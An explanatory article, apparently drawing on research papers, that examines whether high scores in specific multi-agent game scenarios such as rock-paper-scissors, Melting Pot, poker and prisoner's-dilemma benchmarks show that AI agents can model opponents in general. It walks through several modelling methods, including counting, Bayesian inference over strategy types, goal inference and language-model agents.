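# Do scenario-specific tests show that AI agents can model opponents in general?

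## What opponent modelling is, and the argument from a test score

Opponent modelling, in artificial intelligence and game theory, means predicting another agent's actions, goals, beliefs or strategy and using those predictions to choose one's own actions. A poker program that bluffs more against a player because she folds too often is modelling an opponent. A warehouse robot does the same with a partner when it predicts which aisle a co-worker will take and chooses another. Researchers test this ability by having an AI agent play a game with other agents and counting the points it wins. People often treat a high score as evidence of a general ability to work out what others want and what they will do. That inference depends on four premises, any of which could be false.

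In opponent modelling, an opponent may be a rival, a partner, or someone whose interests only partly overlap with one's own. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the term to early work on competitive games such as chess, and researchers kept it when they began to study partners. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists negotiation and cooperative tasks among the uses of opponent modelling.

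Whether the inference holds matters most to people who deploy agents among strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car company that cannot know in advance whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) points to language-model assistants, which meet a varied public and, increasingly, other AI agents. Retraining a large model for each user is too expensive, so these assistants have to adapt within the interaction itself. No developer can test an agent against everyone it will meet, but a modest test can stand in for those encounters if good scores in a few scenarios are evidence of a general ability. Otherwise, the developer has learnt little about how the agent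 will handle opponents that weren't in the test.

### Games, histories and strategies

An agent is a program or person that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. In a game, each agent receives a payoff, a number that depends on what all the agents did. The history of play is the record of past moves. A strategy (or "policy" in machine learning) is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for every possible history. This definition allows a huge number of strategies, even in a simple game. One round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories, and a strategy may respond differently to each.

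*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), sorts games by how the players' payoffs relate. Rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive, or zero-sum, because the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. In a purely cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff. In the textbook's example, two players each pick A or B, and each gets 10 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. Most situations outside the laboratory are mixed-motive, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each loses 1, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

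### A hundred rounds against Rock

Suppose the agent under test, called the focal agent, plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays Rock. Riemer and colleagues open their paper with this case. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes such an opponent in its benchmark, a program called RockBot.

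The best response to an opponent is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against that opponent. Always playing Paper is the best response to an opponent that always plays Rock, and it earns 100 points, but it loses 100 points to an opponent that always plays Scissors. Every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent that picks its moves uniformly at random, so every strategy is a best response to that opponent.

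An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, which guarantees each an expected payoff of at least zero. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the equilibrium player wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, averaging 100 points less than it would by always playing Paper. Equilibrium strategies don't offer the same safety in games with partners. In the matching game, "both pick A" and "both pick B" are each equilibria, and an agent that picks A earns nothing if its partner picks B.

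Regret is the payoff an agent lost by not playing the best response to its actual opponent. Equilibrium play against constant Rock has an expected regret of 1 per round, or 100 over the match. An agent that guesses at random in round one and then always plays Paper has an expected regret of 1 for the whole match.

This is regret as Riemer and colleagues define it. Albrecht and colleagues give another common definition, which holds the opponent's observed moves fixed and compares the agent's score with what the best single action would have earned against them. The two definitions agree for RockBot but differ once the opponent reacts. Take ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that always cooperates loses 10 points. With Tit-for-Tat's ten cooperative moves held fixed, constant defection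 would have lost nothing, so the hindsight regret is 10. But the real Tit-for-Tat would have retaliated from round two, and constant defection would have lost 27. The best play is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which loses 9, so regret against the actual opponent is 1. Only this version is much use for judging opponent modelling, because a decent model of Tit-for-Tat has to include the retaliation.

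### What a scenario is

Much of the vocabulary comes from Melting Pot, a suite of tests that Leibo and colleagues built for groups of learning agents. The substrate is the game itself, including its rules, its layout, and what each player can observe and do. The background population is the set of agents that the test designer places in the game with the focal agent. A scenario is one substrate combined with one background population. In the running example, the substrate is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which both players see all past moves, and the background population is RockBot alone. Replacing RockBot with a program that always plays Scissors creates a new scenario with the same substrate.

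Lanctot and colleagues use one substrate, a match of 1,000 rounds, and a background population of 43 programs from two competitions in the early 2000s. Some are as simple as RockBot, while others run several predictors of the opponent and follow whichever has done best recently. One of their main measures is an agent's average payoff against a program drawn at random from the 43.

In Melting Pot, the score is also a payoff, averaged over the focal agents but not the background players. Agents can practise in the substrate, but they don't meet the background population until the test. The background players are therefore called held-out opponents, and the test is called zero-shot.

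### From history to payoff

A model of another agent, in Albrecht and Stone's definition, is a function that takes in some part of the history and returns a prediction about that agent: its next move, say, or its goal. Techniques for building such functions differ enormously, but their place in decision-making is always much the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the model as a function *m* that turns the history *h* into an estimate of the opponent's strategy, *m*(*h*). A best-response rule takes that estimate, along with the history, and produces an action. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, carry the chain through to the payoff:

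history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The new moves and the payoff then join the history, and the next round begins.

At round 11 against RockBot, the chain starts from a history of ten Rocks. A crude forecast counts the opponent's past moves and adds one to each count so that no move gets a probability of zero. This gives Rock a probability of 11/13 and Paper and Scissors 1/13 each. Paper would then win with probability 11/13 and lose with probability 1/13, so its expected payoff is 10/13, compared with 0 for Rock and −10/13 for Scissors. The agent therefore plays Paper as its best response. RockBot plays Rock, and the agent's total goes up by one.

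RockBot is easy to predict. Lin and colleagues say other opponents can be hard to predict because they may change strategy while the agent is still learning it, and because they may be modelling the agent in turn, so that each has to guess what the other guesses.

The total reflects only the payoff, not the earlier steps in the chain. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the forecast probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors, the expected payoffs are *r* − *s* for playing Paper, *s* − *p* for Rock and *p* − *r* for Scissors. Paper is therefore a best response whenever *r* is at least a third and *s* is at most a third. An agent that gives Rock a 40% chance, Paper 35% and Scissors 25% is badly wrong about RockBot, but it still plays Paper and scores the same as an agent with a perfect forecast. Xie and colleagues make the same observation about a game with two actions, where all forecasts on the same side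 of one half lead to the same move. An agent that plays Paper out of habit, with no forecast at all, also gets the point.

### The argument

Inferring from an agent's payoff that it modelled its opponent, and then that it can model opponents it has never met, requires an argument something like the following.

**Observation.** An agent scores highly in a scenario.

1. A high score in that scenario requires fitting one's play to the particular opponent.
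2. An agent that fits its play to the opponent does so by predicting the opponent.
3. The agent inferred the prediction from interaction. Nobody supplied it, and nobody trained it into the agent for that scenario.
4. An agent that does this in the tested scenarios would do it with other opponents and in other games.

**Conclusion.** The agent has a general ability to model opponents.

Parts of this argument appear in published papers. Lanctot and colleagues write that to exploit the programs in their benchmark, learning agents must "correctly deduce their strategies from observations", which combines the first three premises. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the problems in Melting Pot "seem to require agents that understand trust, generosity, and forgiveness". The generality claimed for Melting Pot is narrower than premise 4. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the protocol measures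 how agents cope with unfamiliar individuals and assumes that the agents already know the substrate, so it does not test them on new games.

A rock-paper-scissors example shows how each premise can fail. It has four simple agents. The first plays the equilibrium strategy, and the second always plays Paper. The third starts with Rock, repeats any move that has just won, and otherwise steps to the next move in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. The fourth is the counting agent from round 11, which starts with a random move. Each agent plays three scenarios of 100 rounds, each against a different opponent. The first opponent is RockBot. The second always plays one move, which the designer draws at random before the match. The third cycles through Rock, Paper, Scissors in order, as another program in Lanctot and colleagues' population does. Simple arithmetic gives the agents' average totals.

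| Agent | RockBot | One fixed move, drawn at random | Cycling opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Paper | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat wins, else step on | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Counting | 99 | 99 | −33 |

Premise 1 fails when RockBot is the only opponent, because an agent that always plays Paper gets the top score and would have played the same way against anybody. Drawing the opponent's fixed move at random solves this problem. Riemer and colleagues propose checking whether a set of opponents requires adaptation by drawing two of them, playing the best response to one against the other, and measuring the regret. For the three fixed-move opponents, the regret averages one point per round, the same as the equilibrium player's.

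An agent can also fit its play to an opponent without predicting anyone, contrary to premise 2. The agent that repeats its wins uses only its own last move and the result, and it does as well as the counting agent against any fixed move. Riemer and colleagues would accept this, because they argue that researchers should define the capability by the problem it solves, and that an agent can in principle play optimally without any explicit model of its partner. Their view seems right if the only concern is points against these particular opponents. It is less suited to inferring from the score how an agent will do against new ones, because a rule about repeating wins carries over to different cases than a forecast does.

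Premise 3 is about where a prediction came from. A designer may have written "your opponent always plays Rock" into the agent's instructions, or the agent may have played thousands of practice matches against RockBot. Either way, it can predict Rock and play Paper from the first round, so its score is no evidence that it could have worked out RockBot's strategy by watching it play.

The counting agent is a problem for premise 4. When the opponent repeats one randomly drawn move, the earlier premises all hold, because a high score requires adaptation, the agent adapts by forecasting, and the forecast comes from the history. But against the cycling opponent, it does worst of the four. It counts moves and ignores their order, so in each cycle it averages zero against Rock, ties with Paper and loses to Scissors. An agent whose forecast depended on the opponent's previous move would win nearly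 every round. The meaning of "general" is debatable, but a model that fails when the opponent cycles through its moves is far from general.

If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Similarly, a low score doesn't show that an agent can't model its opponent. An agent may correctly predict Rock in every round and still not play Paper, and its total would look just like that of an agent that couldn't predict its opponent's moves.

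## How agents build models of other agents

The counting agent lost to the cycling opponent because its model left out the order of moves. Every other method of opponent modelling also assumes something about other agents, and it learns fast if the assumption is true but can do very badly if it isn't. Anyone who knows an agent's method can therefore often name opponents that would beat it, however well it has scored so far.

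In their 2018 survey, Albrecht and Stone sort methods for modelling other agents into seven families. An agent can estimate the probabilities of another agent's actions directly, compare its behaviour with a list of known types, label it with a trained classifier, recognise its goals and plans, or reason about what it believes. The other two families are graphical models, which represent decisions as networks of linked variables, and group modelling, which treats several agents as a unit. Language-model agents have since combined methods from several of these families.

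### Counting past actions

The simplest method is to count the other agent's past actions. In fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone trace to a 1951 paper by Brown, each player assumes the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and plays the best response. The counting agent is a fictitious player whose model consists of three counts, each starting at one.

Such an agent is slow to notice a change. Suppose an opponent plays Rock for ten rounds and then Scissors for the rest of the match. After the ten Rocks, the counts are 11 for Rock and 1 each for Paper and Scissors. After *n* Scissors, the expected payoff is proportional to 10 − *n* for Paper and to *n* for Rock. The agent therefore keeps playing Paper, and losing, for five rounds. In the sixth, the two moves have equal expected payoffs, and in the seventh the agent switches to Rock. If the opponent had played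 Rock 100 times first, the agent would have lost 50 rounds before switching. Giving recent moves more weight shortens the delay but makes the estimate noisier when the opponent isn't changing.

Keeping a separate set of counts for each possible previous move would solve the problem of order. But the designer has to decide which situations to separate, and their number grows quickly. The last three rounds of rock-paper-scissors can go 729 ways, so most of these sequences never come up in a match of 100 rounds. Albrecht and Stone call the relevant parts of the history "decision factors" and warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the modelling agent doesn't know these factors and can't reconstruct them.

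### Bayesian inference over a list of types

An agent can learn much faster if it starts with a list of strategies that its opponent might be using. Each strategy, called a type, assigns a probability to every move. The agent begins with a prior probability for each type. After each move, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that type assigned to the move, then rescales the results so they add up to one. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, averaged over the types.

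Take a list with two types, "always Rock" and "uniformly random", and give each a prior of one half. The opponent plays Rock three times. "Always Rock" gave that sequence a probability of 1, and "uniformly random" gave it (1/3)³, or 1/27. Bayes' rule then gives

P(always Rock | three Rocks) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/27) = 27/28,

or about 96%. The chance of a fourth Rock is 27/28 + (1/28 × 1/3), which is 41/42. The counting agent, which has seen the same three moves, puts it at only 4/6. The extra confidence comes entirely from the list, since the Bayesian agent has ruled out in advance any opponent that merely likes Rock.

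Suppose instead that the opponent is the one that switches to Scissors after ten rounds, which fits neither type. By the end of round ten, "always Rock" is 59,049 times as probable as "uniformly random". The opponent then plays Scissors in round 11. That move has zero probability under "always Rock", so the probability of that type drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. "Uniformly random" now has a probability of one, and keeps it even if the opponent plays Scissors a thousand times in a row. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer any move. If it breaks ties at random, its average score is zero from then on, while the simpler counting agent is winning every round by round 17.

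In this example, softening the types makes the problem worse. If "always Rock" becomes "Rock 98% of the time, and Paper and Scissors 1% each", the probability of this type falls below 4% within four rounds of the switch and keeps shrinking, but it never reaches zero. Paper has a positive expected payoff against the mostly-Rock type and an expected payoff of zero against the random one. The agent therefore plays Paper for the rest of the match and loses every round, even though its beliefs are close to the best its list of types allows.

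A better fix is to include changes in the opponent's behaviour in the model. Suppose the list contains "always Rock", "always Paper", "always Scissors" and "uniformly random", and the agent assumes a 5% chance before each round that the opponent picks a new type from the list. After ten Rocks and one Scissors, the agent gives "always Scissors" a probability of about two thirds and plays Rock in the next round, having lost only once. This works because the designer thought of switching, but an opponent could depart from the list in some other way. Albrecht and Stone write that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the added complexity, and they still list changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

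### Inferring goals from actions

Writing out a list of strategies is impractical when an opponent can move around a building, because the list would need a probability for every step from every position. Inverse planning generates the list from the opponent's possible goals. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), by the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, is the standard reference and uses the method to explain how people interpret each other's movements. The modelling agent assumes that the other agent plans fairly sensibly. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely a sensible planner would be to take each action. It then applies Bayes' rule to the actions it sees to estimate how likely each goal is.

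Suppose a warehouse robot sees a worker in an aisle with shelf A on her left and shelf B on her right. The robot assumes that a person steps towards her goal 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time. If the two shelves were equally likely to be her goal at first, two steps to the left make A 81 times as likely as B. The robot can also use this conclusion to predict her route somewhere it has never seen her walk, because it can plan a route to the goal on any map, whereas a table of her past steps would not help there.

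The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the other agent plans sensibly. Suppose a worker wants a box that someone has moved from A to B without telling her. She will still walk to A, and a robot that assumes she knows where the box is will conclude that she wants something else. Richer versions infer beliefs as well as goals, but this multiplies the possibilities, so ten goals and ten beliefs make a hundred combinations. Albrecht and Stone note that methods for recognising complex plans often face exponential growth in the number of hypotheses. A rival that knows it is being observed can also mislead the observer by taking a few steps towards something it doesn't want.

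### Modelling what others think

Some opponents also model the focal agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes one that always plays the best response to the focal agent's last move. An agent that has just played Rock can expect Paper, so it should play Scissors. It can then expect Rock and should play Paper, and so on. This strategy wins every round and leads the opponent to play each move equally often, so the opponent's overall move frequencies don't help predict its next move. An agent that counted the opponent's moves separately for each of its own last moves would find the pattern after a few losses. An agent with a recursive model can derive the pattern from the opponent's goal.

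The most general formal version is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed in the 2000s. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent acting in a world that it can't fully see. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The interactive version adds other agents to the state, including their beliefs, which may be about the first agent. After each step, the agent goes through every candidate model of the other agent, works out what the other agent would have done and seen if that model were correct, and updates the beliefs inside the model. It then reweights the models using its own observations. Because beliefs about other agents' beliefs could nest forever, the designer sets a maximum depth. At level 0, an agent treats the others as part of the environment.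 The amount of computation grows quickly with depth, since ten candidate models at each of three levels make a thousand nested combinations.

The k-ToM agents of Devaine and colleagues apply the same idea to simple repeated games in which two players each choose between two options. A 0-ToM agent attributes no thoughts to its opponent. It estimates how likely the opponent is to pick each option and lets the estimate drift over time. A 1-ToM agent assumes that it is playing a 0-ToM agent, so it works out what such an opponent would have learnt from the 1-ToM agent's own moves, predicts the opponent's next choice and responds to that. An agent at level 2 or above assigns a probability to each lower level its opponent might have, and updates these probabilities along with estimates of traits such as how fast the opponent learns. Because the levels increase in difficulty, researchers also use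 k-ToM agents as test opponents.

Deeper reasoning isn't always better. Suppose an opponent always plays Rock and an agent has been winning with Paper. If the agent assumes its opponent is tracking its moves, it will expect Scissors next, play Rock, and tie. Considering several levels of reasoning at once helps avoid this mistake, but an agent can only consider levels below its own. A 2-ToM agent, for example, models 0-ToM and 1-ToM opponents but not other 2-ToM agents.

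### Learning to model from many examples

In all these methods, a person decides in advance what form a model of another agent can take. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn this form from examples. ToMnet predicts what an agent will do next in small grid worlds from its past behavior. A character net turns the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing the agent, and a mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction net combines the two to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking, and the places it will visit.

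ToMnet trains on many different agents so that it learns how to learn about a new one. The researchers compare this to Bayesian inference, in which the network's fixed weights act as a prior that captures what the training agents had in common, and the numbers it computes for a particular agent act as a posterior. The comparison is fairly exact in their simplest experiment, where each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities and ToMnet trained on a thousand such agents. Its predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer given the process the researchers used to generate the agents.

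A harder experiment used 120 agents that were themselves neural networks, of three kinds. One kind couldn't see the maze, one could see but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. Without being given these labels, ToMnet learnt to tell the kinds apart and predict each accordingly. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that explored by keeping the wall on their right and those that kept it on their left. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet also passed a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne test, a child psychology task in which an object moves while somebody isn't looking and the observer has to predict where that person will search.

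The 120 agents in ToMnet's final test were not in its training data, but they were the same three kinds of agent with the same four favourite objects, trained from different random starting points. In the simplest experiment, predictions got worse when the researchers tested networks on a kind of agent they hadn't been trained on. ToMnet therefore generalises to new individuals, but much less well to new kinds of individual. These results concern only forecasting, since ToMnet was given the entire maze and every move and never had to choose an action. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, with a single network that makes predictions about several kinds of teammate from the point of view of several kinds of observer.

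### Adapting without an explicit forecast

An agent can also learn to respond to others without forecasting their next move. In *Options as Responses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) built such an agent, called OPRE, for a game named Running With Scissors. Two players walk around a grid, each seeing only a small area, and pick up items that stand for rock, paper and scissors. When one player tags the other, the game compares their collections and rewards them by the usual rules. Neither can see the other's collection, but a player that explores can notice which items are missing from the map.

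OPRE has a set of learned behaviours, or options, and a rule for choosing among them. Its probability of taking action *a* after observations *x* is

μ(*a* | *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*) η(*a* | *x*, *z*),

where *z* labels a group of opponent situations that call for the same response, *p* is the agent's estimate of which group it is facing, and η is the behaviour for that group. During training, the learning program can see what the opponent saw. It uses this information to work out the right group after the fact, and it trains *p* to reach the same answer from the agent's own observations. During play, the agent has only *p*.

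The split helps with a problem that simpler learners have. Suppose an agent collects rocks competently but loses to an opponent with paper. If the agent has a single policy, the loss pushes it to change how it collects rocks. OPRE can instead learn that it should have picked a different option, without changing how it collects rocks.

Whether OPRE has an opponent model depends partly on the definition, and on the one used here it is a borderline case. It has no module that outputs "she will play Paper", but *p* depends on the opponent and guides the agent's choices, and Vezhnevets and colleagues describe training *p* as learning a model of the opponents' behaviour. The groups come from the opponents OPRE met in training, and it can respond to an unfamiliar opponent only by mixing responses it already has. In the original experiments, this was enough to outperform standard learning agents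 against held-out opponents, although 12 of the 14 opponents in the held-out population had been rewarded for sticking to a single item.

### Hypothetical Minds

Language models offer a way round the fixed list of types, because they can propose new hypotheses in words while the game is going on. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that does this, and tested it in four Melting Pot games. In the two-player version of Running With Scissors, it goes through these steps after every encounter:

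1. It estimates what the opponent played. The opponent's collection is hidden, so the language model works backwards from the agent's own collection and the payoff.
2. It scores its earlier hypotheses by whether they predicted that move.
3. If no hypothesis has scored well enough, it writes a new one, such as "my opponent always plays scissors". It sees its best earlier attempts and can revise them.
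4. It predicts the opponent's next move from its best hypothesis and picks a counter.
5. It breaks the plan into smaller goals, and ordinary code turns these into movements.

The scoring uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to describe how animals learn associations. Each hypothesis starts with a value *V* of 0. A correct prediction earns a reward *r* of +1 and a wrong one earns −1, and the value then moves 30% of the way towards the reward:

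*V* ← *V* + 0.3 (*r* − *V*)

Four correct predictions in a row raise a new hypothesis's value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which passes the validation threshold of 0.7. The agent then plans using that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. A single mistake always puts the value back below the threshold, because even a value of 1 falls to 0.4.

The agent therefore reacts quickly when an opponent switches after ten rounds. "Always Rock" has a value of 0.97 by then, and the first Scissors cuts it to 0.38. The agent starts writing hypotheses again, and unlike the Bayesian agent it can propose "played Rock ten times and then changed to Scissors" even if nobody thought of it beforehand. The rule works less well against opponents that randomise. A hypothesis that predicts correctly with probability *q* has an average value of 2*q* − 1, which reaches 0.7 only if *q* is at least 85%. If an opponent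 plays Rock 70% of the time, a perfectly accurate description of it averages 0.4 and keeps gaining and losing its validated status.

Cross and colleagues ran Hypothetical Minds in 30 scenarios, with five episodes in each. They compared it with OPRE, PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and the language-model agents ReAct, Reflexion and PlanReAct. Hypothetical Minds had the highest average score in 20 of the 30 scenarios.

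| Game | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds first | First in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 9 | 9 | – |
| Running With Scissors, eight players | 8 | 6 | PlanReAct 1, Reflexion 1 |
| Collaborative Cooking | 3 | 3 | – |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 2 | OPRE 8 |

Hypothetical Minds had its largest lead against opponents that always play the same move. It averaged 50.5 against a player that always collects rock, while the runner-up, Reflexion, averaged 17.9. Against the opponent that counters the agent's last move, Hypothetical Minds averaged 23.2 and PlanReAct 21.1, a difference well within the margin of error. OPRE scored almost zero in all nine two-player scenarios, even though Vezhnevets and colleagues designed it for an earlier version of the same game.

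In Collaborative Cooking, two players on opposite sides of a kitchen make soup together. With a skilled partner, Hypothetical Minds scored 628 and the next best agent scored 403. With a partner that never moves, the scores were 427 and 398. This roughly fits the idea that the advantage came from modelling the partner, since there is little to model in a partner that stands still. But the lead was also small with a half-trained partner (499 to 456), which fits that explanation less well.

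Cross and colleagues list among their contributions that the agent outperforms the other methods "in every environment", but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that it doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that OPRE gathers items more efficiently, and that fixed rules such as always defecting can score well in this game without identifying the partner.

PlanReAct plans in the same way and differs only in lacking the module that generates and tests hypotheses, so the big gap between the two in most two-player scenarios is good evidence that the module helps. The researchers also tested variations of the module in two-player Running With Scissors. Asking the language model separate questions for each step worked better than asking everything at once, and scoring and revising hypotheses improved results further. Most of the gain came from keeping any old hypotheses at all, and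 keeping more than three added little. A version without the prompts about the opponent's strategy did well against adaptive opponents but poorly against fixed ones. It also scored its hypotheses by payoff instead of by prediction, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 lowered the scores in every game where the researchers could test them.

Hypothetical Minds also relies heavily on manual work for these particular games. The language model receives a list of coordinates instead of the screen image. A program produces the list by cutting the image into small squares and matching each with squares that a person has labelled. Another program finds routes and aims at opponents. In the cooking game, custom code recognises the partner's actions, and the researchers added a module to stop the agent from repeating failed moves.

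The prompts contain the rules, the payoffs and a fair amount of advice. The agent is advised to collect at least five items of one kind and to expect opponents to collect just one kind nearly always. The prompts also include the possibility that the opponent is "playing the same pure policy every time", with an instruction to exploit this if one item keeps winning. Cross and colleagues write that the prompts contain no knowledge of which strategies the opponents are using. This is correct for any single opponent, but the prompts do describe the sort of opponent to expect, and many of the test opponents are of that sort. The other language-model agents had the same supporting code and shared prompts, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the agent could model opponents in a game nobody had prepared it for, and the researchers list the hand-built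 scaffolding and the supplied rules as limitations.

### Two designs from 2026

Two papers at the 2026 conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) try to improve on language-model agents of this kind. One changes how the agent uses its predictions, and the other changes how the agent makes them.

In *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026) keep the hypotheses, scoring rule and threshold of Hypothetical Minds. Their agent, Reflective Hypothetical Mind (RHM), adds one step to review each round for mistakes and another to revise its strategy. They added these steps in response to a failure in the prisoner's dilemma. Against Tit-for-Tat, their version of Hypothetical Minds defected for the immediate gain, the opponent retaliated, and both kept defecting. RHM got back to cooperation. With their payoffs, defecting in all ten rounds earns 28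 points, and cooperating throughout earns at least 54.

This is odd, because Tit-for-Tat is one of the two prisoner's dilemma opponents against which Hypothetical Minds outperformed all the other agents in Cross and colleagues' tests. The prompts may explain the difference. The original prompt includes instructions to maximise reward over the whole episode and to "keep in mind the long-term consequences" of actions. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4 and different forms of the game, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

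It is also unclear why RHM's review step helps. Its formula uses hindsight regret, which holds the opponent's move fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting therefore always has zero regret, while cooperating has a regret of 4 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if it defects. The formula for choosing a strategy combines this regret with the expected payoff against the predicted move, and in a single round both favour defection. If RHM learns to cooperate, the most likely reason is that the language model's written review includes something the formula leaves out.

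Liu and colleagues tested RHM in four repeated games, mostly against scripted opponents, with five runs each. In rock-paper-scissors, RHM did best against every opponent, although Hypothetical Minds did about as well against opponents that always play the same move. RHM also led in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among battlefields. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o with no extra modules did better than RHM against three of the six opponents. The paper proves that RHM eventually finds the best response, assuming that the opponent's strategy doesn't change and is among RHM's hypotheses. An opponent that switches strategies after ten rounds violates the first assumption, as it did for the Bayesian agent.

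*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on predicting the opponent's next move. SOM, short for structured opponent modelling, builds one diagram of how the opponent decides, whereas RHM keeps several competing descriptions of the opponent. The diagram is a structural causal model, a network whose arrows run from causes to effects. At first, an arrow runs from everything the agent can observe directly to the opponent's action. After each round, the language model generates a possible explanation for the opponent's action, and SOM adds the steps in that explanation to the diagram. In rock-paper-scissors, it might add "adjustment" between the agent's last move and the opponent's reply. To predict a move, the language model works through the diagram one step at a time, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

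SOM keeps the steps that the language model suggests most often and deletes the rest. A language model can repeat a plausible but false explanation, so the steps SOM keeps may still be wrong. The examples are a better safeguard because SOM saves them only after a correct prediction. Cao and colleagues accept that the arrows represent patterns in the data and that nobody has verified them as causes of the opponent's behaviour.

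The researchers tested SOM in an auction, a word game with hidden roles, and a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 100 and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. In the number game, SOM won 53% of the time on average, while the best alternative, which prompts the model to reason recursively about others, won 45%. The researchers also added SOM's parts one by one and tested each version against a GPT-4o agent prompted to reason step by step.

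| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With deletion of rare steps | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With saved examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The first addition cut the prediction error by nearly 13 points and raised the win rate by 15 percentage points. The second cut the error by only 3 points but raised the win rate by 32 percentage points. A win rate is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent's predictions have improved, at least in this game.

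SOM had five practice episodes before the test, and the researchers then froze its diagram, so the main results measure how well it uses a model it has already built. In another experiment, they copied the diagram and examples built by GPT-4o into a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and its win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31%. The score alone would not have shown that the smaller model was using knowledge of the opponent that it hadn't inferred itself.

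No study directly compares the two designs. Liu and colleagues used different games and opponents from Cao and colleagues, and SOM's tests didn't include Hypothetical Minds.

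## High scores that need no model of the opponent

In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, playing the same strategy whoever was at the table. Pluribus is a well-known counterexample to the argument's first premise, that a high score requires an agent to fit its play to the particular opponent.

### Winning with a fixed strategy

Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained their poker program, Pluribus, by having it play against copies of itself for eight days, with no data from human games. This produced a basic strategy for the whole game. During a match, Pluribus also searches for better moves in the current hand, but its strategy "does not adapt to the observed tendencies of the opponents". It responds to a large bet the same way however often the bettor has bluffed before.

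Pluribus can't model its opponents, but it has beaten poker players who could model it. According to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes) per hand in one experiment, which is a very high rate. In another, an elite player played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown told the magazine that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to study it and adapt.

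Pluribus does make some assumptions about other players. When it searches, it assumes each of them may play out the hand using Pluribus's own basic strategy or a variant that folds more, calls more or raises more. It considers the same four strategies whether a player is cautious or reckless, so they aren't a model of any particular player.

Equilibrium play only breaks even in rock-paper-scissors because every move averages zero points against it. In most games, some moves do worse than others against equilibrium play. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, Feather, which loses to the other three and ties with itself. The equilibrium strategy still plays Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each. Against an opponent that plays Rock in 80 rounds and Feather in 20, it averages 20 points, because Feather loses every time. The agent ignores the opponent's preference for Rock,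 and always playing Paper would have earned 100 points. A designer who saw only the 20 points could still think that the agent had found a weakness.

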